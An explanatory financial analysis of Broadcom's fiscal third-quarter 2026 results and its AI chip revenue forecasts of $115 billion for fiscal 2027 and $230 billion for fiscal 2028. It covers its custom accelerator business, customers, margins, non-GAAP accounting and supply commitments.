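# Broadcom's fiscal third-quarter 2026 results and its $115 billion AI chip forecast for fiscal 2027

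## Broadcom and the business of custom AI chips

On September 2, 2026, Broadcom, an American supplier of chips and business software, reported revenue of $29.6 billion for its fiscal third quarter, 86 percent more than a year earlier. AI chips accounted for $16.7 billion of that revenue. That afternoon Hock Tan, the chief executive since 2006, told stock analysts to expect about $115 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028.

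The quarter's figures are in Broadcom's earnings release (2026). Tan gave the two annual forecasts, which are not in the release, on the conference call that followed. StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026) has the full transcript in English and Chinese.

Broadcom grew largely by buying other companies. Its *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report it files with the American stock market regulator, traces the company's origins to Bell Labs and Hewlett-Packard. The acquisitions it lists include LSI, Brocade, CA, Symantec's corporate security business and VMware.

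Broadcom reports its results in two segments. Infrastructure software, which made up 30 percent of revenue in the quarter, is mainly VMware, whose programs let a company run a private cloud on its own machines instead of renting computers from Amazon or Microsoft. The segment also includes mainframe tools, security software and equipment for storage networks. Because software costs very little to reproduce, the segment's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 94 percent.

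Semiconductors made up the other 70 percent. Most of that is what Broadcom calls AI semiconductor revenue, which comes from sales of custom AI accelerators and the networking parts that connect them. The rest comes from older lines such as broadband, wireless and storage chips. Broadcom publishes no separate profit figure for AI semiconductors, so anyone estimating what it earns on them has to work from the figures for the whole segment.

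### How a custom accelerator is made

An accelerator is a processor built to do the huge amount of arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia sells general-purpose accelerators, called GPUs, to many customers. Broadcom develops each of its accelerators, which it calls XPUs, with one customer for that customer's own AI work.

The customer first specifies what the chip has to do, and Broadcom competes for the job. The competition can be long, and Broadcom may spend heavily on engineering before it knows whether it has won. Winning does not guarantee orders, because the customer can still delay, cancel, switch to a rival or finish the work in-house. Broadcom warns in its annual report that it may then be unable to sell the chip to anyone else, because the design is custom.

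Broadcom contributes proven circuit designs and the skill to combine them with the customer's logic. The most important designs move data. A SerDes (serializer/deserializer) turns many slow parallel signals into one very fast stream and back again, so that data can move on and off a chip quickly. Other designs link several pieces of silicon inside one package, or connect the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside it. Once the chip design is finished, engineers "tape out", meaning they send it to the factory. Fixing a serious mistake after that requires another round of design and manufacture. Tan told analysts that Broadcom has consistently taken Google's chips from definition to production without such repeats, and faster than anyone else. This is Broadcom's assessment of its own work, but it explains what customers are paying for.

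Broadcom contracts out production of the wafers, the silicon discs that carry the processors. In fiscal 2025, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produced about 95 percent of the wafers that outside factories made for Broadcom. TSMC also serves some of Broadcom's competitors and is free to put other customers first. Memory makers supply the HBM. Packaging firms then mount the processor and memory on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that carries power and signals between them and the rest of the machine. TSMC, Advanced Semiconductor Engineering, Amkor and others each do some of the assembly and testing. Because substrates are scarce, Broadcom is building its own substrate plant in Singapore, which Tan expects to start using in fiscal 2027.

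Broadcom then ships the chip. It records revenue from most of its products when title and control pass to the buyer in Penang, Malaysia, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report for the quarter that ended on May 3. The chip still has to be installed in a server, the server in a rack (a cabinet of connected machines) and the rack in a data center.

Broadcom's statements about whether it sells whole racks have varied. In its annual report of December 2025, it described selling or leasing racks built around its XPUs as a new business model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Broadcom planned to sell "chips only" to some customers. Tan went further on that month's earnings call, answering an analyst's question about racks and chips with "No rack. It's all chips" (MarketBeat, *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). By September he was again describing customers who ask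 for computing capacity as chips "or in some cases, even in the form of racks", but he did not say how many. Because a rack contains many parts from other companies, selling racks brings in more revenue per accelerator, but a smaller share of that revenue is gross profit.

### Who earns what

Broadcom does not disclose what it pays TSMC or the memory makers for a particular chip. The nearest thing is the semiconductor segment's accounts for the quarter to May 3. Out of every $100 of revenue, about $30 went on production, which covers wafers, memory, packaging and Broadcom's own factories. Research took $7 and overhead $1. The remaining $62 was operating profit, which makes the operating margin 62 percent. (Segment profits leave out staff pay in shares and some other costs.)

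An XPU on its own probably leaves less than that. Kirsten Spears, then the chief financial officer, said in June that custom chips such as Google's carry lower margins than the rest, while AI networking has "very rich margins". The next quarter fits the description. XPUs rose from roughly 60 percent of AI revenue to 73 percent, and the segment's gross margin slipped from about 70 percent to 67. (Her successor, Amie Thuener, first gave it as 76 on the September call and later corrected herself.)

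Memory is part of the reason for the lower gross margin. If a chip costs $30 to make and sells for $100, the gross margin is 70 percent. If Broadcom adds $20 of memory and raises the price by the same amount, to $120, the gross profit is still $70, but the margin falls to 58 percent. Tan has asked investors to watch the operating margin instead, because research and overhead grow far more slowly than sales. That is reasonable as long as sales keep growing.

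Broadcom also carries more of the risk than it used to. In its annual report, it said that it generally had no long-term capacity commitments with its manufacturers and bought almost everything by individual purchase order. By May 3, 2026, it had signed binding commitments to buy $55.2 billion of goods and services, mainly inventory, in fiscal 2027 and another $72.9 billion in fiscal 2028. Although Broadcom holds firm contracts from customers, its commitments to suppliers for those two years total about $128 billion, or 1.8 times its $71.1 billion in revenue for the first nine months of fiscal 2026.

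### What the networking chips do

Large AI models do not fit on one accelerator, so engineers spread the work over dozens or thousands of them. The chips have to exchange partial results before the calculation can continue, and slow connections leave expensive processors idle.

A switch directs this traffic. It is a chip with many connections that receives packets of data and sends each one towards its destination. Broadcom's main line, Tomahawk, uses Ethernet, the open standard that also connects office computers, so equipment from different makers can work together. Tomahawk 6 handles about 100 terabits (100 trillion bits) per second. Broadcom sells one version with connections of 100 gigabits per second and another with about 500 connections of 200 gigabits per second. Its successor, Tomahawk 7, doubles the total capacity, and Broadcom has already sent the design to the factory.

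The accelerators inside a rack work almost as one machine, an arrangement the industry calls "scale-up". They sit close enough together to be connected with copper cable. Latency, the delay before data arrives, matters most here, and Broadcom designed a separate chip, Tomahawk Ultra, to keep it low. Charlie Kawwas, who runs the semiconductor business, said customers were starting to install the chip for scale-up in the quarter from August to October.

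Networks between racks ("scale-out") have to carry large volumes of data over longer distances. Tomahawk 6 started out in these networks, though some customers now use it inside racks as well. The links often run over optical fiber, and Broadcom also makes the lasers and signal-processing chips for them. A third chip family, Jericho, connects one data center to another.

Broadcom can earn networking revenue from data centers that contain none of its accelerators. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) quotes Kawwas as saying that nearly all the big data center operators that build XPUs with Broadcom use Tomahawk 6, as do some that don't build XPUs with the company. Some GPU clusters also run on Broadcom's switches, so a customer that went back to Nvidia for processors might still buy switches from Broadcom.

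### The six customers

Six companies buy XPUs, and Broadcom has named four of them.

Google, the oldest customer, has worked on its TPU, or tensor processing unit, for about ten years. In April 2026 it signed a long-term agreement with Broadcom for future generations of the chip and for networking. The arrangement is not exclusive. The Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek is working on another version of the current TPU, and Tan conceded in June that Google would want "some diversity of sources".

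Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counts as an XPU customer, but the chips Broadcom delivers to it are TPUs designed for Google. Broadcom delivered the seventh generation, Ironwood, to both companies during the quarter. SiliconANGLE put an Anthropic order that Broadcom disclosed in December 2025 at $10 billion. Tan expects Anthropic to be the largest XPU customer in 2027.

Broadcom shipped Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip, in the quarter that ended August 2. Two more generations are in development.

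Meta uses its accelerator, MTIA, for inference (running trained models) and for recommendation. Broadcom planned production shipments for the August to October quarter and three generations of the chip by the end of 2027.

The remaining two are anonymous. In June, Tan said they had placed purchase orders totaling $6 billion, with shipments to begin in late 2026.

This is a short list for a company of Broadcom's size. In fiscal 2025, its five largest end customers already provided about 40 percent of its chip and software revenue, and that share has probably risen now that AI chips alone make up more than half of total revenue. Tan told analysts he was glad to have only six customers with whom to sort out problems with wafers, substrates, memory and building sites, each of which can hold up a project at different times.

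### Fiscal years, calendar years and gigawatts

Broadcom's fiscal year ends on the Sunday closest to October 31. The third quarter of fiscal 2026 ended on August 2, 2026, and the fourth on November 1. Fiscal 2027, the year covered by the $115 billion forecast, began the next day and runs to October 31, 2027. As of early December 2026, fiscal 2027 is five weeks old, and Broadcom has not yet reported its fourth-quarter results for fiscal 2026, which are due on December 9.

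This makes "2027" ambiguous. On the September call, Tan used it for both the fiscal year in which Broadcom will book revenue and the year in which a customer will deploy chips. A data center due to start work in December 2027 is a 2027 deployment to its owner, but Broadcom would book the revenue in fiscal 2027 if it delivered the chips in September and in fiscal 2028 if it delivered them in November. Revenue from chips for a site that opens in January 2027 may fall in fiscal 2026. The gap between sale and deployment can last months, and it grows if the customer is late in securing what the industry calls land, power and shell (a site, an electricity supply and a building).

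Customers measure these deployments in gigawatts, based on how much computing equipment a site can power. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It can run 500,000 accelerators if each draws two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, or 250,000 if each draws four. Newer chips draw more power, so a gigawatt runs fewer of them, but each chip costs more. Tan argues that these effects roughly cancel out, keeping Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt fairly stable from one generation to the next.

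### Forecasts and adjusted profits

Public companies usually publish guidance, a forecast for the next quarter. In June Broadcom's guidance for third-quarter revenue was $29.4 billion, and actual revenue was slightly higher. Its guidance for the fourth quarter is $34.8 billion. The figures for fiscal 2027 and 2028 are an outlook, a looser forecast that Thuener said was meant to show the trajectory of growth. Broadcom does not intend to update the outlook each quarter, so it would not mean much by itself if the company didn't mention the $115 billion forecast on December 9.

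Investors compare results and guidance with the consensus, the average of analysts' predictions. Broadcom reported third-quarter earnings of $3.32 per share and revenue of $29.59 billion, above the consensus of $3.24 and $29.36 billion given in SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026).

Those earnings per share are "non-GAAP": they leave out certain costs that GAAP, the standard American accounting rules, requires a company to count. Under GAAP, the figure was $2.68. Operating profit was $20.1 billion on the non-GAAP measure and $16.0 billion under GAAP. About half of the $4.1 billion difference was amortization, the gradual writing-off of what Broadcom paid for companies such as VMware, an expense that has little to do with how the chip business is doing now. Nearly all the rest was pay in shares, which is harder to dismiss because it recurs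 every quarter and dilutes existing shareholders' holdings. The margins that Tan and Thuener quote are also non-GAAP.

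## The reported quarter

Broadcom's revenue for the three months to August 2, 2026 was $29.591 billion, up from $15.952 billion a year earlier. Most of the increase came from AI chips, whose revenue grew 221 percent over the year, from about $5.2 billion to $16.7 billion, and 54 percent from the previous quarter.

Broadcom's earnings release divides revenue only into its two segments, semiconductors ($20,839 million) and software ($8,752 million). On the conference call, Tan said XPUs made up 73 percent of AI revenue, or about $12.2 billion, according to StatementDog's transcript. That leaves about $4.5 billion for networking.

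| Revenue, $ billion | Quarter to Aug 3, 2025 | Quarter to May 3, 2026 | Quarter to Aug 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPUs | 3.4 | 6.5 | 12.2 |
| AI networking | 1.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Other chips | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Software | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Total | 16.0 | 22.2 | 29.6 |

The XPU and networking figures for the two earlier quarters are estimates based on the growth rates and rough shares that executives gave on their calls. They suggest that XPUs supplied nearly all the growth in AI revenue after May. Networking grew by perhaps 5 percent, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 10 percent. Tan expects networking to grow as fast as XPUs over the next few years, though it did not this quarter. Among the older chips, broadband and server storage sales rose and wireless sales fell.

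In June, Broadcom (2026) had forecast $16.0 billion of AI revenue and $29.4 billion of total revenue. AI chips beat their forecast by $0.7 billion, but total revenue beat its forecast by only $0.2 billion, so software and the older chips together must have come in about $0.5 billion below the implied forecast.

"AI semiconductor revenue" is management's own category, which accounting rules do not define. Tan quotes the figure in the release, but it does not appear in the financial tables. A data center can use the same Ethernet switch for AI and for ordinary traffic, and outsiders cannot check how Broadcom classifies such sales. Relabeling could not have produced the growth, however, because the whole semiconductor segment grew by $11.7 billion over the year. Revenue from Broadcom's other chips also rose by 5 percent, and it would probably have fallen if the company had moved many older products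 into the AI category.

### Software's unusually good quarter

Software revenue rose 29 percent from a year earlier, and the segment's operating margin rose 6.5 points to about 84 percent. At that margin, software produced roughly 37 percent of Broadcom's operating profit from 30 percent of its revenue.

Some of that growth may be due to timing. Annual recurring revenue (ARR), which usually means the yearly value of the subscriptions in force, rose only 15 percent. The two rates can differ because when a customer signs a contract that it cannot cancel at will, Broadcom records the license portion as revenue at once, even if the customer pays over several years. In its report for the quarter to May 3, Broadcom put this upfront license revenue at $1,964 million, or 27 percent of software revenue. It also warned that the mix of cancelable and non-cancelable contracts makes revenue vary between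 periods.

The August release has no figure for upfront licenses, but it shows that "other current assets" grew by $2.5 billion during the quarter. In May, about 80 percent of that line was contract assets, meaning revenue Broadcom had recorded but not yet billed. A jump in upfront licenses would produce such a rise, although prepaid expenses could also explain part of it.

The timing affects the profit margin because licenses cost almost nothing to supply. If software revenue had grown by 15 percent, in line with ARR, revenue and profit would each have been about $0.95 billion lower, and the operating margin would have been about 66.8 percent instead of the record 67.9. Broadcom does not expect another jump in the fourth quarter, for which it forecasts software revenue of about $8.7 billion.

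Tan also sees an opportunity for VMware among companies that want to run AI on their own machines, and Broadcom has announced VMware Private AI Cloud for them. He gave no revenue figure for it.

### From GAAP to non-GAAP profit

To get from GAAP operating income of $15,955 million to the non-GAAP figure of $20,095 million, Broadcom added back:

- $2,006 million of amortization on acquired assets
- $2,019 million of pay in shares
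- $115 million of restructuring and other charges

The schedule in the May report has amortization falling from about $7.9 billion in fiscal 2026 to $5.7 billion in fiscal 2028. If nothing else changed, annual GAAP profit would therefore be more than $2 billion higher by fiscal 2028. The drawback of excluding amortization is that the non-GAAP figures include the profits of the companies Broadcom bought but never the price it paid for them.

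Excluding stock-based compensation hides more, because it made up $1,344 million, or 46 percent, of Broadcom's $2,895 million research expense in the quarter. The non-GAAP results therefore include just over half of that expense.

Even the GAAP expense can understate the cost to shareholders, because Broadcom values employees' shares at their price on the day it grants them. In the first half of fiscal 2026, employees received 41 million shares that were worth an average of $85.50 each when granted, or about $3.5 billion. The shares were worth $13.5 billion when employees received them. In the same period, Broadcom spent $8.45 billion buying back 25 million shares, but the number of shares outstanding still rose.

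This expense could grow again. In spring 2025 Broadcom granted two years' worth of awards at once, and it has not made a normal annual grant since. The unvested awards outstanding on May 3 had an average grant value of $140, while the few that Broadcom made in the preceding six months averaged $324. The next large round will be much more expensive unless the share price falls a long way or Broadcom grants fewer shares.

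A fairer measure of the current business might count stock-based compensation as an expense but exclude amortization and restructuring costs. On that basis, the operating margin was 61 percent, up from 51 percent a year earlier. The GAAP margin rose from 37 to 54 percent, and Broadcom's preferred non-GAAP margin rose from 65.5 to 67.9 percent. The non-GAAP margin is the highest of the three but shows the smallest improvement over the year.

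The gap between Broadcom's GAAP and non-GAAP results narrows further down the accounts. The non-GAAP figures include a higher tax charge, $3,118 million instead of $2,187 million. Net income was $13,088 million under GAAP and $16,372 million non-GAAP. The non-GAAP earnings of $3.32 per share also use a slightly larger share count, 4,937 million instead of 4,887 million.

Broadcom's June guidance included adjusted EBITDA, one of its more generous profit measures because it also excludes depreciation (the gradual wearing-out of factories and equipment). Its September profit guidance uses only operating income. The change makes little difference for now, since depreciation was only $171 million in the quarter, but it will matter more as Broadcom expands its laser factories and finishes its substrate plant.

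### Why the operating margin rose as the gross margin fell

The next table shows where each $100 of revenue went, on the non-GAAP basis.

| | Quarter to Aug 3, 2025 | Quarter to May 3, 2026 | Quarter to Aug 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | $21.65 | $22.89 | $25.01 |
| Research and overhead | $12.81 | $9.83 | $7.08 |
| Operating profit | $65.54 | $67.28 | $67.91 |

Over the year, production costs rose from 21.6 to 25.0 percent of revenue, which lowered the gross margin from 78.4 to 75.0 percent. Research and overhead fell by 5.73 percentage points as a share of revenue, so the operating margin still rose by 2.4 points.

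Gross margin fell over the full year almost entirely because software's share of revenue dropped from 43 to 30 percent. Software has a gross margin of 94 percent, compared with 67 percent for semiconductors. Thuener's other figures imply that the semiconductor margin was also about 67 percent a year earlier, so the new memory-heavy chips had little to do with the decline.

Only after May did the growing share of XPUs pull down the chip segment's own gross margin.

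Research and overhead spending rose only slightly, from $2,044 million a year earlier to $2,096 million in the latest quarter, while revenue nearly doubled. Tan and Thuener call this operating leverage. Spending in the chip segment rose 22 percent, to about $1.2 billion, but Broadcom offset most of that increase by cutting software spending from roughly $1.1 billion to a little over $0.9 billion. It can't keep doing that for many years without underfunding the software business.

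Tan told analysts to "stop focusing on gross margin" and expects to sustain the operating margin. Whether he can depends on how much Broadcom earns on each additional chip sale.

Between the May and August quarters, semiconductor revenue rose by $5.8 billion and the segment's production costs rose by about $2.3 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue brought in about 60 cents of gross profit. Since nearly all the extra revenue came from XPUs, 60 percent is a reasonable guess at their gross margin. The guess assumes that margins on everything else stayed the same. If memory also became more expensive for chips that Broadcom was already selling, the true figure is higher.

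If the gross margin on new sales is about 60 percent, operating leverage cannot keep the operating margin at 68 percent, even if research spending does not grow. Suppose semiconductor revenue doubles from its August level at that gross margin, while software revenue and all research and overhead spending stay the same. Quarterly operating profit would rise by 62 percent, to $32.6 billion, but the operating margin would fall to 64.6 percent. If the new sales instead had the semiconductor segment's current gross margin of 67 percent, the operating margin would be 67.5 percent, almost unchanged.

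Some signs of the less favorable case have already appeared. The semiconductor segment's operating margin slipped from about 62 to 61 percent after May, even though its revenue grew by 39 percent in one quarter. The company-wide margin rose only because software did so well. Broadcom's fourth-quarter guidance is for a gross margin of 73 percent and an operating margin of 66 percent. That leaves research and overhead at about 7 percent of revenue, the same as now, so they would not offset any of the next fall in gross margin.

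The pressure on margins would ease if networking, which has higher margins, grew as fast as XPUs, as Tan expects. A lower gross margin need not hurt shareholders, since memory passed on at cost leaves gross profit in dollars unchanged. Tan is therefore right that gross margin is a poor guide to how much money Broadcom makes. His claim that the operating margin will hold is more doubtful, because Broadcom has already had most of the benefit of operating leverage. Research and overhead still take seven percent of revenue, so reducing their share can add at most seven points to the operating margin, and growth in chip research will use up some of that.

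### Cash and the balance sheet

Broadcom's operations generated $14,197 million of cash. After $532 million of capital spending, free cash flow was $13,665 million, or 46 percent of revenue, the same share as in the previous quarter. Paying employees partly in shares also makes this figure higher, because it uses no cash. If Broadcom had paid that amount in cash, free cash flow would have been closer to $11.6 billion before any tax effect.

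Broadcom's unpaid customer invoices rose from $7.1 billion in early November 2025 to $13.7 billion on August 2, 2026, or from about 36 days of revenue to 42. Part of the increase may come from Broadcom selling fewer invoices to banks for early payment, since the invoices it keeps stay on its balance sheet until customers pay. It sold $600 million of them in the quarter to May 3, down from $1,750 million a year earlier. Unpaid invoices had equaled 44 days of revenue in May, so the August quarter shows no sign of customers falling behind on payments.

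Inventory rose from $2.3 billion in November to $4.5 billion in August. Almost all of the increase came before May, as Broadcom's stock of finished goods nearly tripled. In the August quarter, production costs rose by 44 percent and inventory by less than 5 percent. This suggests that Broadcom built up chips ahead of large deliveries and then delivered them, rather than accumulating goods that customers no longer wanted.

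Broadcom's unpaid bills to suppliers also grew, from $2.3 billion in May to $4.0 billion. This raised the quarter's cash flow by about $1.6 billion, but the company will have to pay those bills. Growth in unpaid customer invoices reduced cash flow by $2.9 billion, so the two changes together lowered it.

Broadcom used much of the cash to reduce its debt. It repaid $5.6 billion during the quarter, leaving $59.4 billion on the balance sheet, and repaid another $1.5 billion soon after the quarter ended. It bought back no shares. With $24.0 billion in cash, it had net debt of $35.4 billion, down from $49.0 billion in November. The remaining debt is mostly long-term, with an average interest rate of 4 percent and an average of 7.4 years to maturity. Interest cost $778 million in the quarter, about 5 percent of GAAP operating income.

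The rest of the balance sheet has also strengthened. In August 2025, Broadcom had liabilities of $92.3 billion and shareholders' equity of $73.3 billion (Broadcom, 2025). A year later, liabilities had fallen to $88.5 billion and equity had risen to $99.7 billion. However, $124 billion of Broadcom's $188 billion of assets is goodwill and other intangible assets, mostly from acquisitions. Lenders could not recover much by selling these, so they depend on Broadcom continuing to earn money.

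Broadcom's biggest obligations to suppliers, $128 billion of purchase commitments for fiscal 2027 and 2028, are not on its balance sheet. At the August quarter's pace, its production costs over two years would total about $60 billion, less than half that amount. The commitments are better evidence of management's confidence than anything Tan said on the call, because Broadcom has to honor them whether or not its sales grow. They do not prove that sales will grow. At the August quarter's pace, AI revenue would be $67 billion a year, $48 billion less than the forecast for fiscal 2027. Broadcom also records a sale when a chip changes hands, often to a distributor, so its accounts don't show how many of the chips delivered this summer are already running in a data center.

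## Management's forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028

Broadcom forecasts that its AI revenue will double in fiscal 2027 and again in fiscal 2028. On September 2, Tan raised the forecast for fiscal 2026, gave a more precise figure for 2027 and gave a figure for 2028 for the first time.

| Fiscal period | AI revenue forecast in June | AI revenue forecast in September |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | about $20.8 billion (implied) | $21.7 billion |
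| 2026 | $56 billion | $58 billion |
| 2027 | more than $100 billion | about $115 billion |
| 2028 | growth, but no figure | $230 billion |

Tan rounded up the 2026 forecast, so the increase is a little smaller than it looks. AI revenue for the first three quarters plus guidance for the fourth comes to $57.6 billion. Broadcom had already earned $0.7 billion of the $1.6 billion increase by beating its third-quarter forecast.

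Tan also told analysts that Broadcom was on target to exceed $30 of earnings per share in fiscal 2028.

### How the 2027 forecast developed

In March 2026, Tan said he had "line of sight" to more than $100 billion of AI revenue in 2027, according to CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success* (2026). He stressed that this was "just chips" and excluded the parts from other companies that go into a complete rack. AI revenue was then $8.4 billion a quarter, so Broadcom would have to triple that pace to reach $100 billion in a year.

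He repeated the forecast in June and specified that he meant the fiscal year. He also told Harlan Sur of JPMorgan that 2027 would be in the range of twice 2026, according to MarketBeat's transcript. Twice the $56 billion then expected for 2026 is $112 billion, and twice the current $58 billion is $116 billion. The September forecast of $115 billion is therefore still about twice the 2026 figure, which has risen slightly. It is more precise than "more than $100 billion", but it does not show that the prospects for 2027 improved much over the summer.

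Tan has not divided the $115 billion between accelerators and networking. In June he expected networking to settle at around 30 percent of AI revenue. At that share, the forecast would include about $35 billion of networking parts and $80 billion of accelerators.

In September 2025, Broadcom's board offered Tan more than 600,000 shares if AI revenue reached $90 billion in any 12-month period from fiscal 2028 to fiscal 2030, and three times as many if it exceeded $120 billion. DIGITIMES (2025) put the value of the full award at more than $616 million. MarketBeat (2025) called the growth needed to reach even the lower target by 2028 "staggering". Broadcom now expects to pass $90 billion in fiscal 2027, before the award period begins, and to reach nearly twice the upper target in 2028. Tan has a large personal stake in AI revenue, but the award depends on actual sales, so he gains nothing under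 it from an optimistic forecast.

### What the different terms commit Broadcom to

Tan and Thuener use "guidance" for both the fourth-quarter forecasts and those for fiscal 2027 and 2028, but Broadcom put only the fourth-quarter forecasts in writing.

Broadcom describes even its written guidance as an estimate of what it believed it could achieve as of the release date, and accepts no obligation to revise it unless the law requires it. American securities law also protects companies from most shareholder lawsuits over forecasts that come with adequate warnings. If Broadcom misses its $115 billion forecast, the miss will mainly hurt its credibility and share price.

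"Line of sight" has no accounting or legal definition. Tan seems to use it for sales he can trace to a known customer's plans, whether or not the customer has placed an order. In March he used the phrase for 2027. By September he was using it for 2028 and said that Broadcom had "secured the supply" for 2027.

Secured supply means Broadcom has arranged for enough components to build the chips. These arrangements can bind Broadcom to its suppliers, but they do not oblige any customer to buy the chips.

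Tan's account of supply for 2028 has also changed. In March he said Broadcom had "fully secured" its main components through 2028. In June he was comfortable about 2026 and 2027 but still "working on 2028 and 2029". In September he said Broadcom had secured enough for 2028. He did not explain the differences. The most likely reason is that Broadcom had reserved enough in March for a smaller 2028 plan, and its customers then needed more.

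Broadcom's purchase commitments fit that explanation. If new AI chips earn a gross margin of about 60 percent, as the August quarter's results suggest, chips that sell for $115 billion would cost about $46 billion to make. By May 3, Broadcom had committed to buy more than that, $55.2 billion of goods and services, in fiscal 2027. For fiscal 2028, the chips would cost about $92 billion, and Broadcom had committed to buy $72.9 billion. To cover the full forecast, it would have needed roughly another $20 billion of supply over the summer, though some of that could be reserved factory capacity instead of binding orders.

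Tan expressed more confidence about the two-year total than about either year. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) quotes him as believing "with a pretty high degree of confidence" that Broadcom will ship $350 billion of AI chips over the two years, a rounded sum of the two forecasts. StatementDog's transcript has "won't ship", almost certainly an error, since he was defending the forecasts.

### How much customers have ordered

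In the quarter to May 3, Broadcom received new orders for more than $30 billion of AI chips and shipped $10.8 billion. Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley asked why the gap was so large. Tan answered that customers had learned to order early because they also needed to arrange memory, electricity and buildings. He said the orders were not for immediate delivery and described some of them as "hope to have". With these orders, Broadcom could see demand into 2028, whereas three months earlier it could see only as far as 2027.

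The last figure for the whole backlog, meaning orders received but not yet delivered, dates from December 2025, when Broadcom had $73 billion of AI orders to deliver over 18 months, according to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, the transcript of that month's call. Tan warned analysts not to treat this as a revenue forecast, since more orders would arrive. He was right, as Broadcom expects to have shipped $58 billion in the first 12 of those months.

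Subtracting the $19 billion that Broadcom shipped in the first half of fiscal 2026 from the $73 billion, and adding the $30 billion of new orders, gives a rough estimate of $84 billion for the backlog in May. The true figure was probably higher, because Broadcom did not disclose its AI bookings for the quarter to February 1. Broadcom needs to ship about $153 billion from May 3 to the end of fiscal 2027 to meet its forecasts, and the orders it has disclosed would cover a little over half of that.

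Sur suggested in June that the backlog through fiscal 2027 might be $200 billion or more, which Tan neither confirmed nor denied. On the September call, Broadcom gave no new figure for AI bookings or backlog, so investors cannot tell how much of the $115 billion customers have ordered. This is a serious gap in the evidence for the forecast, but not a reason to think orders have fallen.

Results from Broadcom's older chip lines are a reason for some caution about bookings. In the same quarter to May 3, their bookings exceeded $6 billion, against revenue of $4.2 billion. Tan called this a clear sign of recovery and forecast revenue of $4.5 billion for the next quarter, but revenue stayed at $4.2 billion.

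### Why Tan forecasts less than customers want

In his prepared remarks, Tan said that demand exceeded the $115 billion outlook and that Broadcom would "work to improve supply". When Moore asked about the bottlenecks, Tan said that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" but that he was concerned about whether customers would deploy the chips on time.

The two explanations do not fit together very well. If Broadcom can already ship significantly more in 2027, a component shortage is not what limits the forecast. Tan came closest to reconciling them when he told Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs that different parts of the process could become the bottleneck at different times.

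Broadcom itself has to obtain some of these parts, including advanced wafers and HBM for the accelerators. In June, Timothy Arcuri of UBS asked whether it could get more from its suppliers when a customer raised an order, and Tan replied, "By and large, yes."

Broadcom is relying partly on its new plant in Singapore for substrates. Tan said the plant would address "a key part" of the supply bottlenecks. Blayne Curtis of Jefferies asked whether any XPU customer had decided to use it, but Tan did not say. New factories usually take time to reach full output, so the plant may help more in 2028 than in 2027.

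Broadcom is also more than tripling the capacity of its laser factories over the year, because demand for the lasers used in optical links exceeds the industry's supply. It planned $1.4 billion of capital spending in the fourth quarter, partly for these projects, which is more than it spent in the previous nine months combined.

Other parts are mostly out of Broadcom's control. Besides the HBM packaged with each accelerator, an AI server needs ordinary system memory, which customers generally have to find for themselves. If they can't, finished accelerators may have to wait for the rest of the server.

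Land, power and building shells take the longest to secure, and Tan said they determine when new computing capacity can start operating. Before Broadcom includes a customer's request in its outlook, it asks what sites and electricity the customer has. Tan said he had allowed for delays to some of the roughly 30 gigawatts of capacity that customers want over the two years.

Tan has a good commercial reason to hold back shipments to customers whose sites are not ready, even if this lowers revenue in 2027. Broadcom could still deliver chips to a customer whose building is late, and the customer could store them. But few customers would keep paying for accelerators they could not switch on, and those with unused chips would probably cut later orders.

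He also has a reason to choose a number he can beat. He told Moore that analysts always respond to his forecasts with bigger ones, and that Broadcom tries to be conservative. Outsiders cannot tell how much this caution lowered the forecast and how much the physical limits did, because Broadcom has not published a figure for unconstrained demand or said how much it subtracted.

### How fast sales would have to grow

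AI revenue grew 54 percent in the August quarter, and the fourth-quarter guidance implies another 30 percent. AI revenue would then need to grow only about 11.6 percent each quarter to reach $115 billion in fiscal 2027, with quarterly totals of roughly $24 billion, $27 billion, $30 billion and $34 billion.

If AI revenue stayed at $21.7 billion a quarter, it would total $87 billion for the year, about halfway from $58 billion to $115 billion. When Tan first forecast more than $100 billion in March, Broadcom was much further from that pace.

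For AI revenue to reach $230 billion in fiscal 2028, its growth would have to speed up again, to about 23 percent a quarter. AI revenue would then pass $76 billion in the last quarter of that year, more than Broadcom's total revenue for the first nine months of fiscal 2026.

The contrast is sharper in dollars. AI revenue rose by $5.9 billion in the third quarter, and Broadcom expected it to rise by another $5.0 billion in the fourth. On this path, AI revenue would grow by an average of only $3 billion a quarter in fiscal 2027, but by more than $10 billion a quarter in fiscal 2028.

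A slowdown followed by such a sharp acceleration seems unlikely, and Broadcom probably does not expect exactly this pattern. In June, Tan agreed with Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein that shipments in 2027 would be weighted towards the second half. For example, quarterly AI revenue of $22 billion, $24 billion, $31 billion and $38 billion would still total $115 billion in fiscal 2027. Growth of about 17 percent a quarter from there would be enough to reach the 2028 forecast.

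Broadcom could also do better than its outlook in 2027 and slightly worse in 2028. If AI revenue grew steadily by about 15 percent a quarter, it would be $125 billion in 2027 and $220 billion in 2028, which is the same two-year total.

Broadcom can therefore meet the 2027 forecast even if its growth slows markedly, as long as customers keep taking chips at the fourth-quarter rate. The 2028 forecast is much harder to meet on any of these paths, because it requires Broadcom to add about $115 billion of annual sales in one year, twice the increase it expects in 2027.

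### The earnings target

The target of more than $30 per share is for fiscal 2028. SiliconANGLE reported it as a fiscal 2027 target, which would be very hard to reconcile with Broadcom's other forecasts.

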